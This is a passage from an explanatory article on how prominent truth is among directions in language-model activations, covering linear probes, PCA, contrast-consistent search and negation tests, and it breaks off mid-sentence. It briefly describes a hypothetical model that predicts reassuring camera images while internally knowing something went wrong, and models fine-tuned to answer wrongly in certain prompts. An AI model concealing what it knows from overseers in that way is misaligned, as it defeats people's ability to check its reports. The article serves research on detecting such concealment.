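# How prominent truth is among the directions in a language model's activations

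## What it means for truth to be prominent in a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. While it reads a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which often differ in a regular way between true sentences and false ones. The prominence of truth is largely a matter of how big this difference is compared with everything else the activations encode. It matters most for methods that try to find out what a model knows without being given the right answers, because these methods tend to pick up whatever stands out, which may not be truth.

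### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can have several thousand entries, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

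The position at which an activation is read can affect how prominent truth is in it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, mostly read the activation over the punctuation mark that ends a statement. When they read it over the last word instead, the largest differences between statements sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

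An activation with 5,000 entries is a point in a 5,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space. To project an activation onto a direction, we multiply each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the products, which gives a single score. If true statements tend to score high along a direction and false ones low, we call it a truth direction.

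A linear probe is a small classifier made of one direction and a threshold. To fit one with labels, a researcher supplies activations together with the right answers. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones and uses the result as the direction, which gives a mean-difference probe. Logistic regression, the more common method, adjusts the direction until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The two methods can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark point out that if some other feature lies along a direction that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts the probe to avoid interference from that feature. The probe then classifies well, but its direction is no longer the truth direction.

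Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations has the most variance (the average squared distance from the mean), then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are called principal components. PCA uses no labels, so the researcher has to work out what each component tracks.

Researchers often grade a direction by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the direction does no better than chance. A value of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every false statement scoring higher than every true one.

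### What the studies count as true

"True" in this research almost always means "agrees with the gold label", the answer that a dataset's makers recorded as correct. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) allow any question with a well-defined answer, such as "Are cats mammals?" or "Is 22+59=237?". They also turn reviews and news articles into questions with two possible answers, so "Positive" counts as the true answer for a favourable review.

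Marks and Tegmark define truth more narrowly. They use declarative factual statements, most of them simple and uncontroversial, that their models very likely understand. They exclude correct answers to questions (on their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value), insincere opinions such as "I like that plan", and compliance with instructions to answer wrongly. However, one of their example truths places the city of Sevastopol in Ukraine, which Russia disputes.

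Statements that everybody accepts cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "widely believed" or "believed by educated people", so the definition leaves that distinction out, and Marks and Tegmark do not attempt it. A direction that seems to track truth may therefore track popular belief or text likelihood (the probability the model gives to a text) instead. A gold label may also differ from the model's own judgment, because the model may have the fact wrong, or may be able to judge a statement but not do so while reading it. Burns and colleagues say their method works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. They did not test models that lie, because they knew of no evaluation that would allow it.

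### Four measures of prominence

When researchers call truth prominent, or salient, they may have any of four measurements in mind.

The most literal measure of prominence is how much of the total variance lies along the truth direction and where that direction ranks among the principal components. This is the best guide to what PCA will return, but it is unreliable for most other purposes. For the same model, it depends heavily on which statements are in the dataset. Marks and Tegmark restricted their number comparisons ("x is larger than y") to values between fifty-one and ninety-nine because, when they included smaller numbers, the size of the numbers dominated the top components. Variance also depends on scale, which can be arbitrary. A network could in principle double a feature's size at one layer, halve the weights that read it at the next, and produce the same outputs. Collin Burns,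 the first author of the 2022 paper, gave this as one reason for his unease about methods that look for high-variance directions.

Separation is a probe's AUROC or accuracy on held-out statements. High separation shows that the information is present and can be read out linearly, but not that the feature is large, or that it is truth rather than something correlated with truth in that dataset. In a list of cities and countries, for instance, a probe could do well by tracking how closely the two names are associated.

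Transfer, the performance of a probe on a dataset it was not fitted to, helps show whether the probe relies on a feature that merely correlates with truth. A probe that relies on name association, for example, should fail on a dataset where association does not match truth, and may even label true statements as false. But a feature that correlates with truth in both datasets passes the test as easily as truth does, so the test can only rule out features whose correlation with truth differs between the datasets. Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the model may have a general truth direction that the probe missed when the training set offered one that was easier to find.

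The last measurement is the direction's effect on outputs. A researcher shifts activations along the direction, or removes their component along it, and checks whether the model's answers change as they should. Only this measurement gives evidence about whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark score the effect so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, they fitted two probes to the same statements about cities. The logistic-regression probe scored 0.13 and the mean-difference probe scored 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. A direction can also change the outputs without being a good truth detector. In the same experiment, a mean-difference direction fitted only to separate likely from unlikely endings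 of nonfactual text scored 0.70, but probes fitted to that text were poor at telling true statements from false ones across the datasets.

### A worked example

A toy model shows how much these measures can differ. Its activations have 100 dimensions. Truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along one axis, and topic (geography or arithmetic) moves it by +3 or −3 along another. Half the statements are true, half are about each topic, and truth and topic are independent. Every dimension also has random noise with variance 0.01.

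Truth takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, so its variance is 1, while topic takes +3 and −3 equally often and has variance 9. Noise adds 0.01 along each of the 100 axes, or 1 in all, which brings the total variance to 11. The topic axis has variance 9.01, or 82 percent of the total, and the truth axis ranks second with 1.01, or about 9 percent.

A probe trained on labelled statements still separates true from false almost perfectly. The two groups are 2 units apart on the truth axis, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the gap is 20 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the groups would misclassify about one statement in 10²³. On the first principal component, which is topic, the AUROC for truth is 0.5, no better than chance.

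Small changes to the set-up push the numbers further in either direction:

| Set-up | Variance share of the truth axis | Rank | AUROC on the truth axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ±1, topic ±3 on a separate axis | 9% | 2 | almost exactly 1 |
| Truth ±0.3, topic ±3 on a separate axis | 1% | 2 | 0.99999 |
| Truth ±1, topic ±10 on a separate axis | 1% | 2 | almost exactly 1 |
| Truth ±1, topic ±3 on the same axis | 91% | 1 | 0.75 |

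In the bottom row, truth and topic lie on one axis, and activations cluster at −4 (false), −2 (true), 2 (false) and 4 (true). This axis accounts for most of the variance in the activations, but most of that variance comes from topic, and no single threshold separates the true clusters from the false ones. A direction's variance share includes everything that varies along it, so here it includes variance that truth did not cause.

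One percent of the variance is also less negligible than it sounds. The average axis holds 1 percent when there are 100 dimensions, but only 0.02 percent when there are 5,000, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of dimensions and the shares of the competing features.

Transfer and effect on outputs can also vary independently. If truth lay along a third axis in another dataset, the original probe's AUROC would drop to 0.5 there, but the shares and the separation within each dataset would not change. If later layers did not use the truth axis, shifting activations along it would not change the output.

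Trained networks behave this way too, at least small ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). It got both right on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. Plots of the top components showed clean clusters for the easy property and no clear trace of the hard one. Part of the gap came from learning order, since it narrowed when the network learned the hard property first. This was a simple network trained on artificial inputs, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how prominent truth is in a language model. But it shows that a property can account for a small share of the variance and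 still be important to the model.

### Why methods without labels depend on prominence

Someone who fits a labelled probe can mostly ignore prominence, because in the toy model the labels single out the truth axis however large the variation in topic, given enough examples. Without labels, nothing in the procedure favours truth. PCA returns topic first, and an algorithm that sorts the activations into two clusters also sorts them by topic. Researchers also look for interpretable features with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress activations and rebuild them, and these have a similar bias. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that an autoencoder fitted to minimise squared error will favour high-variance features and may neglect others that matter to the computation.

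Burns and colleagues tried to tilt the contest towards truth in two ways. They built contrast pairs: each question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that one text is true, the other is false, and topic is the same in both. Then they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, to remove the obvious difference in wording. On what remained they fitted a probe by contrast-consistent search (CCS). If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to the two members of a pair, CCS minimises the average of

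[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises a probe that assigns a probability of 0.5 to everything.

Truth satisfies this objective, but so do many other features. Take a probe that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question about animals, and the reverse for every other question. Its loss is zero, though its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Which low-loss solution training finds depends on which ones a linear probe can express and which features are large in the activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that much of the method's success comes from the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning, and that the consistency loss may not be very important. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues themselves got nearly the same accuracy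 from the top principal component of the pair differences. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes knowledge is the most salient feature left once the Yes/No wording is removed, which may not be true.

CCS also does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the test labels and kept the better one, so their reported accuracies could never fall below 50 percent.

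### Burns, Christiano and the number of rivals

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had posed the broader problem behind CCS a year earlier: how to get information out of a model when its predictions don't reveal it. For example, a model that predicts what cameras will show may predict reassuring pictures from cameras that someone has tampered with, while also holding the information that something has gone badly wrong.

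Collin Burns's hope rested on the hypothesis that a language model represents truth and only a few other features like it. Truth should be useful to a model, as sentiment is, because a text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so tracking accuracy helps predict the next words. Few other features behave like truth under negation. A future model might represent "this is true" and "a human would call this true", but it probably wouldn't represent "Bill Gates would call this true" unless the prompt mentioned him. If there are only a handful of truth-like features, a method like CCS could list them all, and picking the right one would take perhaps one to three more bits of information. Burns suggested ways to get those bits without labels. For example, on questions that no human can answer, the human-opinion feature should be near fifty-fifty, while the model's own belief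 should be confident.

One reader objected to the counting with a hypothetical example. Suppose a model gave each fact its own axis, with the fact at +1 and its negation at −1. Every direction whose entries are all +1 or −1 would then give confident, opposite scores to each fact and its negation, and a 100-dimensional space has 2¹⁰⁰ such directions. The reader did not think real models store facts this neatly, but models may well store groups of facts, such as those that one political party accepts and the other rejects. Different combinations of these groups would again yield many truth-like directions.

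Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who co-wrote the 2021 report, replied differently. He argued that methods without labels work when a model represents truth simply enough, and that labelled methods that favour simple solutions need nearly the same condition. So for him the core question was how simply a model represents truth compared with rival answers, above all "whatever answer minimises the training loss". If truth is linear, reading it out is far simpler than calculating what would look true. He thought truth was more likely than not to be the simpler of the two, at least for some time after models pass human level, but he didn't find Burns's argument for this convincing.

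Christiano also wanted larger effects before drawing conclusions. He was not surprised that a probe can match the model's own answers, because features close to the upcoming output should be easy to read. He estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between those answers and a probe trained with labels. The paper's averages imply a smaller share. The model's answers were 62.8 percent accurate, or 67.2 percent after a correction for bias towards one answer, while CCS reached 71.2 percent and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7 percent. CCS therefore closed 40 percent of the gap measured from the uncorrected figure, or 24 percent measured from the corrected one.

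Burns agreed with much of this, including Christiano's interest in trying the methods on models that never read human sentences, such as systems that play Go. But he expected more from methods without labels than Christiano did. He aimed to combine enough properties of truth that only truth would satisfy all of them. He put the chance that future models will represent truth accessibly at 75 to 80 percent, though most of that estimate depended on people being able to prompt or train a model to do so.

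The toy model is relevant to Christiano's point that supervised and unsupervised methods need nearly the same thing. Truth is a single axis in the toy model, which is as simple as a feature can be, and a labelled probe finds it at once. PCA on the same activations returns topic instead. A simple representation is therefore enough when labels are available. Without labels, truth must also vary more than the other features, or the researcher must cancel those features beforehand, as contrast pairs are meant to do.

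## Principal components of unlabelled answer pairs

Burns and colleagues tested how much contrast pairs cancel by running PCA on the pair differences and using the first component as a classifier. If that component separates right answers from wrong ones, then truth, or something correlated with it, is the largest remaining source of variation between the two members of a pair. The result therefore measures prominence fairly directly, but only among pair differences, not in the activations as a whole.

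### From a question to a score

Take a film review that reads "I loved this movie." The method then goes as follows:

1. Write the question out twice, once with each possible answer. One text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative".
2. Feed both texts to the model and record the activation at the last token. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer.
3. Average the activations of all the "positive" texts and subtract the average from each of them. Do the same for the "negative" texts.
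4. Within each pair, subtract one activation from the other.
5. Run PCA on these pair differences and project each one onto the first component.
6. Put the questions that score above zero in one group and the rest in another.

The method doesn't use the correct answers. If it works, one group contains the questions whose correct answer is "positive" and the other contains the rest, but the method doesn't determine which group is which.

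### What cancels and what survives

In the toy model, with truth at ±1 and topic at ±3, the truth axis held about 9 percent of the variance. Now suppose the statements come in contrast pairs. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives 0 on the topic axis and +2 or −2 on the truth axis, for a variance of 4. The noise in the two texts is independent, so its variance doubles to 0.02 per axis, or 2 in all. The total variance falls from 11 to 6, and the truth axis holds 4.02 of that, or 67 percent. Truth is now the first component, since every other axis holds about 0.3 percent.

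In symbols, the two activations are

Yes text: s + w + y·t + noise

No text: s − w − y·t + noise

where s is everything the two texts share, w is the effect of the answer word and t is the effect of truth. The number y is +1 if "Yes" is the right answer to the question and −1 if "No" is. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves 2w + 2y·t + noise, so the shared content has gone. The word effect 2w is the same for every question, and subtracting the group averages removes it. The truth term changes sign with the correct answer, so it survives. (PCA subtracts the overall mean anyway, so step 3 doesn't change which component comes first. It does put the boundary between the two groups at zero.)

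Features other than truth also stay in the pair differences whenever the gap they make between the two members varies from question to question. Text likelihood, agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt, and even topic can do this. Suppose the toy model represented the answer word more strongly after geography questions, so that "Yes" and "No" lay 10 units apart there but only 4 units apart after arithmetic questions. Centring would remove the average gap of 7 and leave +3 for geography and −3 for arithmetic. Topic would then have a variance of 9 against truth's 4, so the first component would be topic again, and truth's share would fall to 27 percent.

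Centring can also remove part of the truth effect. If "Yes" were right for 90 percent of the toy questions, the average pair difference would include most of the shift that occurs when "Yes" is right. Subtracting that average would put the two groups at +0.4 and −3.6 instead of +2 and −2, and truth's share would be 42 percent. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the labels in every dataset.

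### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts from the same centred activations but learns its direction by gradient descent. For each text, the probe computes the score θ·φ + b and converts it to a probability, where φ is the activation, θ is the direction and b is an adjustable offset. The loss for one pair, as given earlier, is the sum of a consistency term, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², and a confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)².

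Each term of the loss penalizes an uninformative solution that the other allows. If a probe gives 0.5 to both texts, the consistency term is 0 but the confidence term is 0.25. If it gives 0 to both, the confidence term is 0 but the consistency term is 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, all of it from the confidence term.

Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and used 0.5 as the cutoff between the two answers.

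They also tried bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two tight clusters. It splits the scores at zero, adds the variances within the two halves and divides the sum by the total variance. In the toy model, this ratio is about 0.01 on the truth axis and about 0.73 on an axis of pure noise. Doubling the scale of a direction doesn't change the ratio, so Burns's worry about arbitrary scale doesn't apply.

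### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models published between 2019 and 2021 on ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, inference from one sentence to another, story endings and common-sense questions. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), fitted on 60 percent of them and tested on the rest. They used about nine wordings of the question for each dataset.

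Their baseline was the model's own answer, which they call zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved examples. For a calibrated version of this baseline, they shifted the cut-off so that both answers came out equally often. Logistic regression trained with labels served as a ceiling. They left the model T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
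|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Top component, main table | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| Top component, appendix | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search, main table | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 69.8 |
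| Bimodal search, appendix | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The top component and the bimodal search have two rows each because the paper prints two sets of figures for them and describes both as the same setting. The averages differ by about a point at most, but the top component's figures for T0 differ by more than six points.

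On average, the top component beats the model's own calibrated answers by two or three points and trails CCS by one or two. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at no more than 0.8 points, so the gap between the top component and CCS is small and may not be real. On RoBERTa, the top component beats CCS.

The gap to the labelled ceiling is much bigger. GPT-J's labelled probe reached 78.1 percent, while its top component reached about 60. Truth could therefore be read out linearly, but it often wasn't the largest difference between the paired answers. The 60 percent is an average, so accuracy may have been nearly perfect on some datasets and at chance on others. GPT-J was the only one of the six models that reads strictly from left to right and predicts the next token, as today's chat models do. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) investigated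 why CCS does poorly on such models and improved it.

Burns and colleagues also took the fact that CCS needs little data as evidence that truth is salient. They fitted it on 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, using 32 samples of each size, and tested it on every wording. CCS often did well with few pairs and sometimes with just one, though results varied a lot between datasets. This is less surprising given the toy model, where a single pair difference is 2 units of truth plus noise with a total length of about 1.4, so it points mostly along the truth axis. A single pair is usable only if the group averages come from other texts, because a single text minus its own average is zero. The test did use labels to choose the wording for fitting, which was the one with the highest zero-shot accuracy.

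The appendix figures come from a table for a different experiment, which tested whether these directions only track the model's upcoming answer. The experiment put a string of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the top component's fell only from 78.8 to 76.7 and that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This suggests the directions carry information beyond the model's output. But it isn't much of a test of lying, because putting correct answers there had a similar effect, and the prefix may just have confused the model.

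### Do the pairs do the work?

The machine-learning researcher Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that the contrast pairs, rather than the new loss, account for nearly all of the performance. He used numbers from the main table (69.2 and 69.8 against 71.2) to calculate that the simpler methods reach 97 to 98 percent of CCS's accuracy, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* repeats this figure. The appendix numbers give a ratio closer to 99 percent.

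These ratios slightly overstate how well the simpler methods do, because guessing already gets 50 percent. If we count only accuracy above 50 percent, the top component reaches 91 percent of CCS's performance in the main table and 95 percent in the appendix, so Emmons's conclusion still holds.

He also showed that the two methods are less different than they look, using a decomposition that he credits to Nora Belrose. Let a and b be the scores of the two members of a pair along some direction. PCA on the pair differences looks for the direction with the largest Var(a − b), and

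Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

Centring makes the average of a and the average of b zero, so this is the same as

E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores lie far from zero, so they correspond to the confidence term in CCS. The last is large when a and b tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. On the truth axis of the toy model, leaving out the noise, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. On the topic axis it is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0, because the two scores are always equal.

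This partly supports Emmons's claim and partly weakens it. PCA does nearly as well as CCS, so the exact form of the CCS loss can't matter much. But PCA also rewards consistency, so its success doesn't show that consistency is useless. And because PCA trades consistency off against variance, it can favour the wrong feature. A feature with variance 3 in each text and no correlation between the two members of a pair has a total of 3 + 3 − 0 = 6, which is more than truth's 4 even though the feature has no consistency.

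The table also has no results for unsupervised probes without contrast pairs, so it shows only that the choice of algorithm matters little once the pairs exist. The toy model suggests the same algorithms would do badly without them. Emmons thought the small remaining gap between CCS and the other methods might come from the offset b, which CCS can adjust and the others fix at zero. He wanted to see AUROCs, which don't depend on a cut-off.

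### Variance, invariance and negative covariance

A team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, turned the decomposition into a family of methods called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Variance and negative covariance are the confidence and consistency parts of the formula above. Invariance penalises a direction if paraphrases of a statement get different scores along it. Supervision is optional and rewards a gap between the average true and the average false activation. Each part contributes a matrix, and the researcher chooses their weights. The best direction is the top eigenvector of the weighted sum. A computer can find it exactly, so the result, unlike that of CCS, doesn't depend on a random starting point.

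The team tested this on the Quirky Models benchmark, whose models are fine-tuned to answer truthfully when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. They fitted probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and measured the AUROC on hard questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the best settings scored 0.648. A mean-difference probe scored 0.63, and the top component of the pair differences scored 0.611.

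EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful, which seems fair given how close these numbers are. The results still bear on prominence, because the best settings all gave weight to variance and none to negation consistency, which hurt results on average across layers. The team had expected variance to be useless because nothing about truth requires it to be large. However, they read the activations at a token position where the fine-tuning hadn't trained the models to behave in these ways.

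### Which component is truth?

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) analysed CCS on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. They used nine datasets, read activations at layer 16 and fitted each probe from 30 random starting points.

They began by removing one term of the loss at a time, on the five datasets where CCS worked well. They used a symmetric confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 or 1 whether or not the two members of a pair get opposite ones. With this term alone, accuracy was between 81 and 100 percent, close to the 87 to 100 percent of full CCS. With the consistency term alone, accuracy fell to between 60 and 70 percent, and it did not recover when they used other means to rule out the empty solution in which both members get 0.5.

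So the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution. Schouten and Bloem argue that it pulls the probe towards high-variance directions, because scores far from zero are easiest to get there. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no overlap with the leading components. This is good evidence that CCS finds truth partly because truth is prominent in these datasets, not just because it is consistent.

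They then checked each of the first five components of the pair differences separately, once at the answer token and once at the full stop after it. The table gives the first component's accuracy and the best accuracy among the five, both in percent.

| Dataset | Answer token, first component | Answer token, best of five | Full stop, first component | Full stop, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
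| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 (1st) | 56 | 94 (4th) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98 | 98 (1st) | 99 | 99 (1st) |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 99 (1st) | 51 | 97 (2nd) |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 (1st) | 53 | 92 (2nd) |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 (1st) | 87 | 87 (1st) |
| EntailmentBank | 82 | 82 (1st) | 86 | 86 (1st) |
| SNLI (inference) | 77 | 77 (1st and 3rd) | 81 | 81 (1st) |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 54 | 71 (2nd) | 49 | 65 (5th) |
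| RTE (inference) | 49 | 68 (2nd) | 58 | 66 (2nd) |

At the answer token, the first component is the best of the five at separating true from false, or ties for best, on seven of nine datasets. One token later, this holds for only four. For the statements about cities, the activations at the full stop still separate true from false almost perfectly, but along the second component rather than the first. A researcher with no labels who used the first component there would do about as well as chance.

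These cases also limit Emmons's claim. At the full stop, CCS had a median accuracy of 92 percent on number comparisons, 98 on cities and 93 on Amazon reviews, while the top principal component got 56, 51 and 53. Both methods used the same pairs, so the CCS loss did matter in these cases.

Schouten and Bloem think PCA fails there because it picks a direction with high overall variance. They drop the variance terms from Emmons's formula and keep only −2Cov(a, b). In the toy model, this gives 2 for truth, −18 for topic and 0 for a feature of any size that is unrelated between the two members of a pair. The method scored 93, 99 and 93 percent on the three problem datasets. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) had already used the sums and differences of paired activations. Its loss gives nearly the same probe weights as CCS at one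 setting and, tentatively, higher accuracy at another.

The success of −2Cov(a, b) is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's finding that negation consistency did harm. However, −2Cov(a, b) was tested on held-out examples from the same dataset at a single layer, while EleutherAI tested transfer to untruthful contexts across all layers. EleutherAI's effects were also small, so I would put more weight on the 40-point differences at the full stop.

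On the COPA dataset, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something bad or good, rather than whether it was right. Each COPA question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the right answer is the more plausible one. No method did much better than guessing, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples that scored highest along their top direction. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer that the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the answer that they were gracious scored −2.3. A sentiment direction is what the cancellation rule predicts, since the two answers to a COPA question often differ in sentiment as well as in plausibility. The next direction predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy.

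The method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tries to deal with unwanted features of this kind by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. According to Schouten and Bloem, it improved both CCS and the top component in various settings. They prefer to keep all the directions and look at their eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the two members of a pair oppose each other along each direction. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was far larger than the rest. The eigenvalues were more even on the datasets where CCS gave different results from different starting points, such as SNLI, where its accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49 to 90 percent. Even eigenvalues are a warning sign that researchers can see without labels, but a single dominant eigenvalue does not show that the feature behind it is truth.

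### What the researcher supplies

These methods don't fit the direction to labels, but they do use labels elsewhere, most visibly in choosing the direction's sign. Burns and colleagues kept whichever sign scored higher on the test set. This makes little difference to a probe that gets 94 percent, because nobody would seriously consider the opposite sign, which gets 6 percent, but it matters more near chance. Under this rule, flipping a coin for each of 400 test questions would average about 52 percent, and a random direction could do better than a coin because it may happen to correlate with the answers.

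In principle, the sign can be found without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements in different groups, so that one should be true and the other false. Then "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true, so how the probe groups these combined statements shows which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues proposed this method but did not use it in their evaluations, and it only works if the model handles "and" and "or" correctly. Bashkansky and colleagues used it to make CCS fully unsupervised. The VINC-S team used labelled examples instead.

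Constructing the pairs supplies more information than the sign does. The researcher needs two candidate answers and must know that exactly one is right. Yes and no meet this condition for any yes-or-no question. For the news topics, Burns and colleagues took the correct topic from the dataset, drew a wrong one at random, and presented them in random order as choice 1 and choice 2. Without the gold label, they could not have been sure that either choice was right. Balancing the datasets also required labels, and calibrated zero-shot also benefits from knowing that the answers split evenly.

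A researcher questioning a model about something nobody knows could still write yes-or-no pairs, but could not check that the answers were balanced or that truth was the main difference between the answers in each pair. The second problem is more serious. For instance, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to 16 models with matched harmful and safe statements, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and interpreted the scores as the models' beliefs. By the cancellation rule, a direction for approval would survive in those pairs as well as one for truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which still uses both CCS and the top component as baselines, reports that most methods found the most salient feature rather than the one the prompt was about.

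## Affirmative and negated statements: one truth direction or two

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else, so this is an easy way to test whether a probe tracks truth or something correlated with it. Some early probes trained on labelled data failed this test. One explanation is that activations contain two truth directions, only one of which separates true from false sentences both with and without "not".

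### Probes that fail on negations

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probe for Meta's 60-layer LLaMA-30B. The probe was a nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, nearly all of them affirmative, and tested it on a topic left out of training. It labelled between 69 and 97 percent of those statements correctly.

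They then negated statements from two of the datasets. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", with the opposite label. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the columns marked "more training", the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements and the negations from the other dataset.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training |
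|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would get about half right. Five of the six probes trained without negations did worse than that. A probe that ignored "not" would give a negated fact the same answer as the affirmative version, and would get only about 18 percent right. The actual accuracy of 37 to 41 percent lies between that and chance, so the word "not" changed the scores, but too little to reverse them.

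Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth itself. Such a feature might be "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed".

They also tried CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. At two of the three layers, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less, so it was detecting negation. They had given both groups the same mean and standard deviation, which should have kept the probe from separating the groups by their wording. However, this leaves other differences, such as correlations between dimensions, and these CCS probes had a hidden layer that could use them.

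### Competing features

Marks and Tegmark suggested that such failures come from two competing features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, while the other correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. The second feature could be "close association", as between Beijing and China. "The city of Beijing is in China" is true and "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but both name the same closely associated places. Text likelihood can behave in the same way, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false.

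On this account, what a plot of the activations looks like depends on which feature is more prominent:

- If truth varies a lot and association only a little, true and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets.
- If association varies a lot and truth only a little, they separate in opposite directions.
- If both vary about equally, the two lines of separation are roughly at right angles.

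Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in the LLaMA-2 models. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations. For "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the two directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. These comparisons don't contain "not", so negation can't be the only source of such conflicts. A feature like "the first number is bigger" would produce the opposite directions seen in the smaller model.

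If this is right, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may have failed because they mixed the two features, not because the model lacked a representation of truth. But the plots don't show what the other feature is, and "close association" is only a guess that fits them.

### The two-direction model

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an equation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

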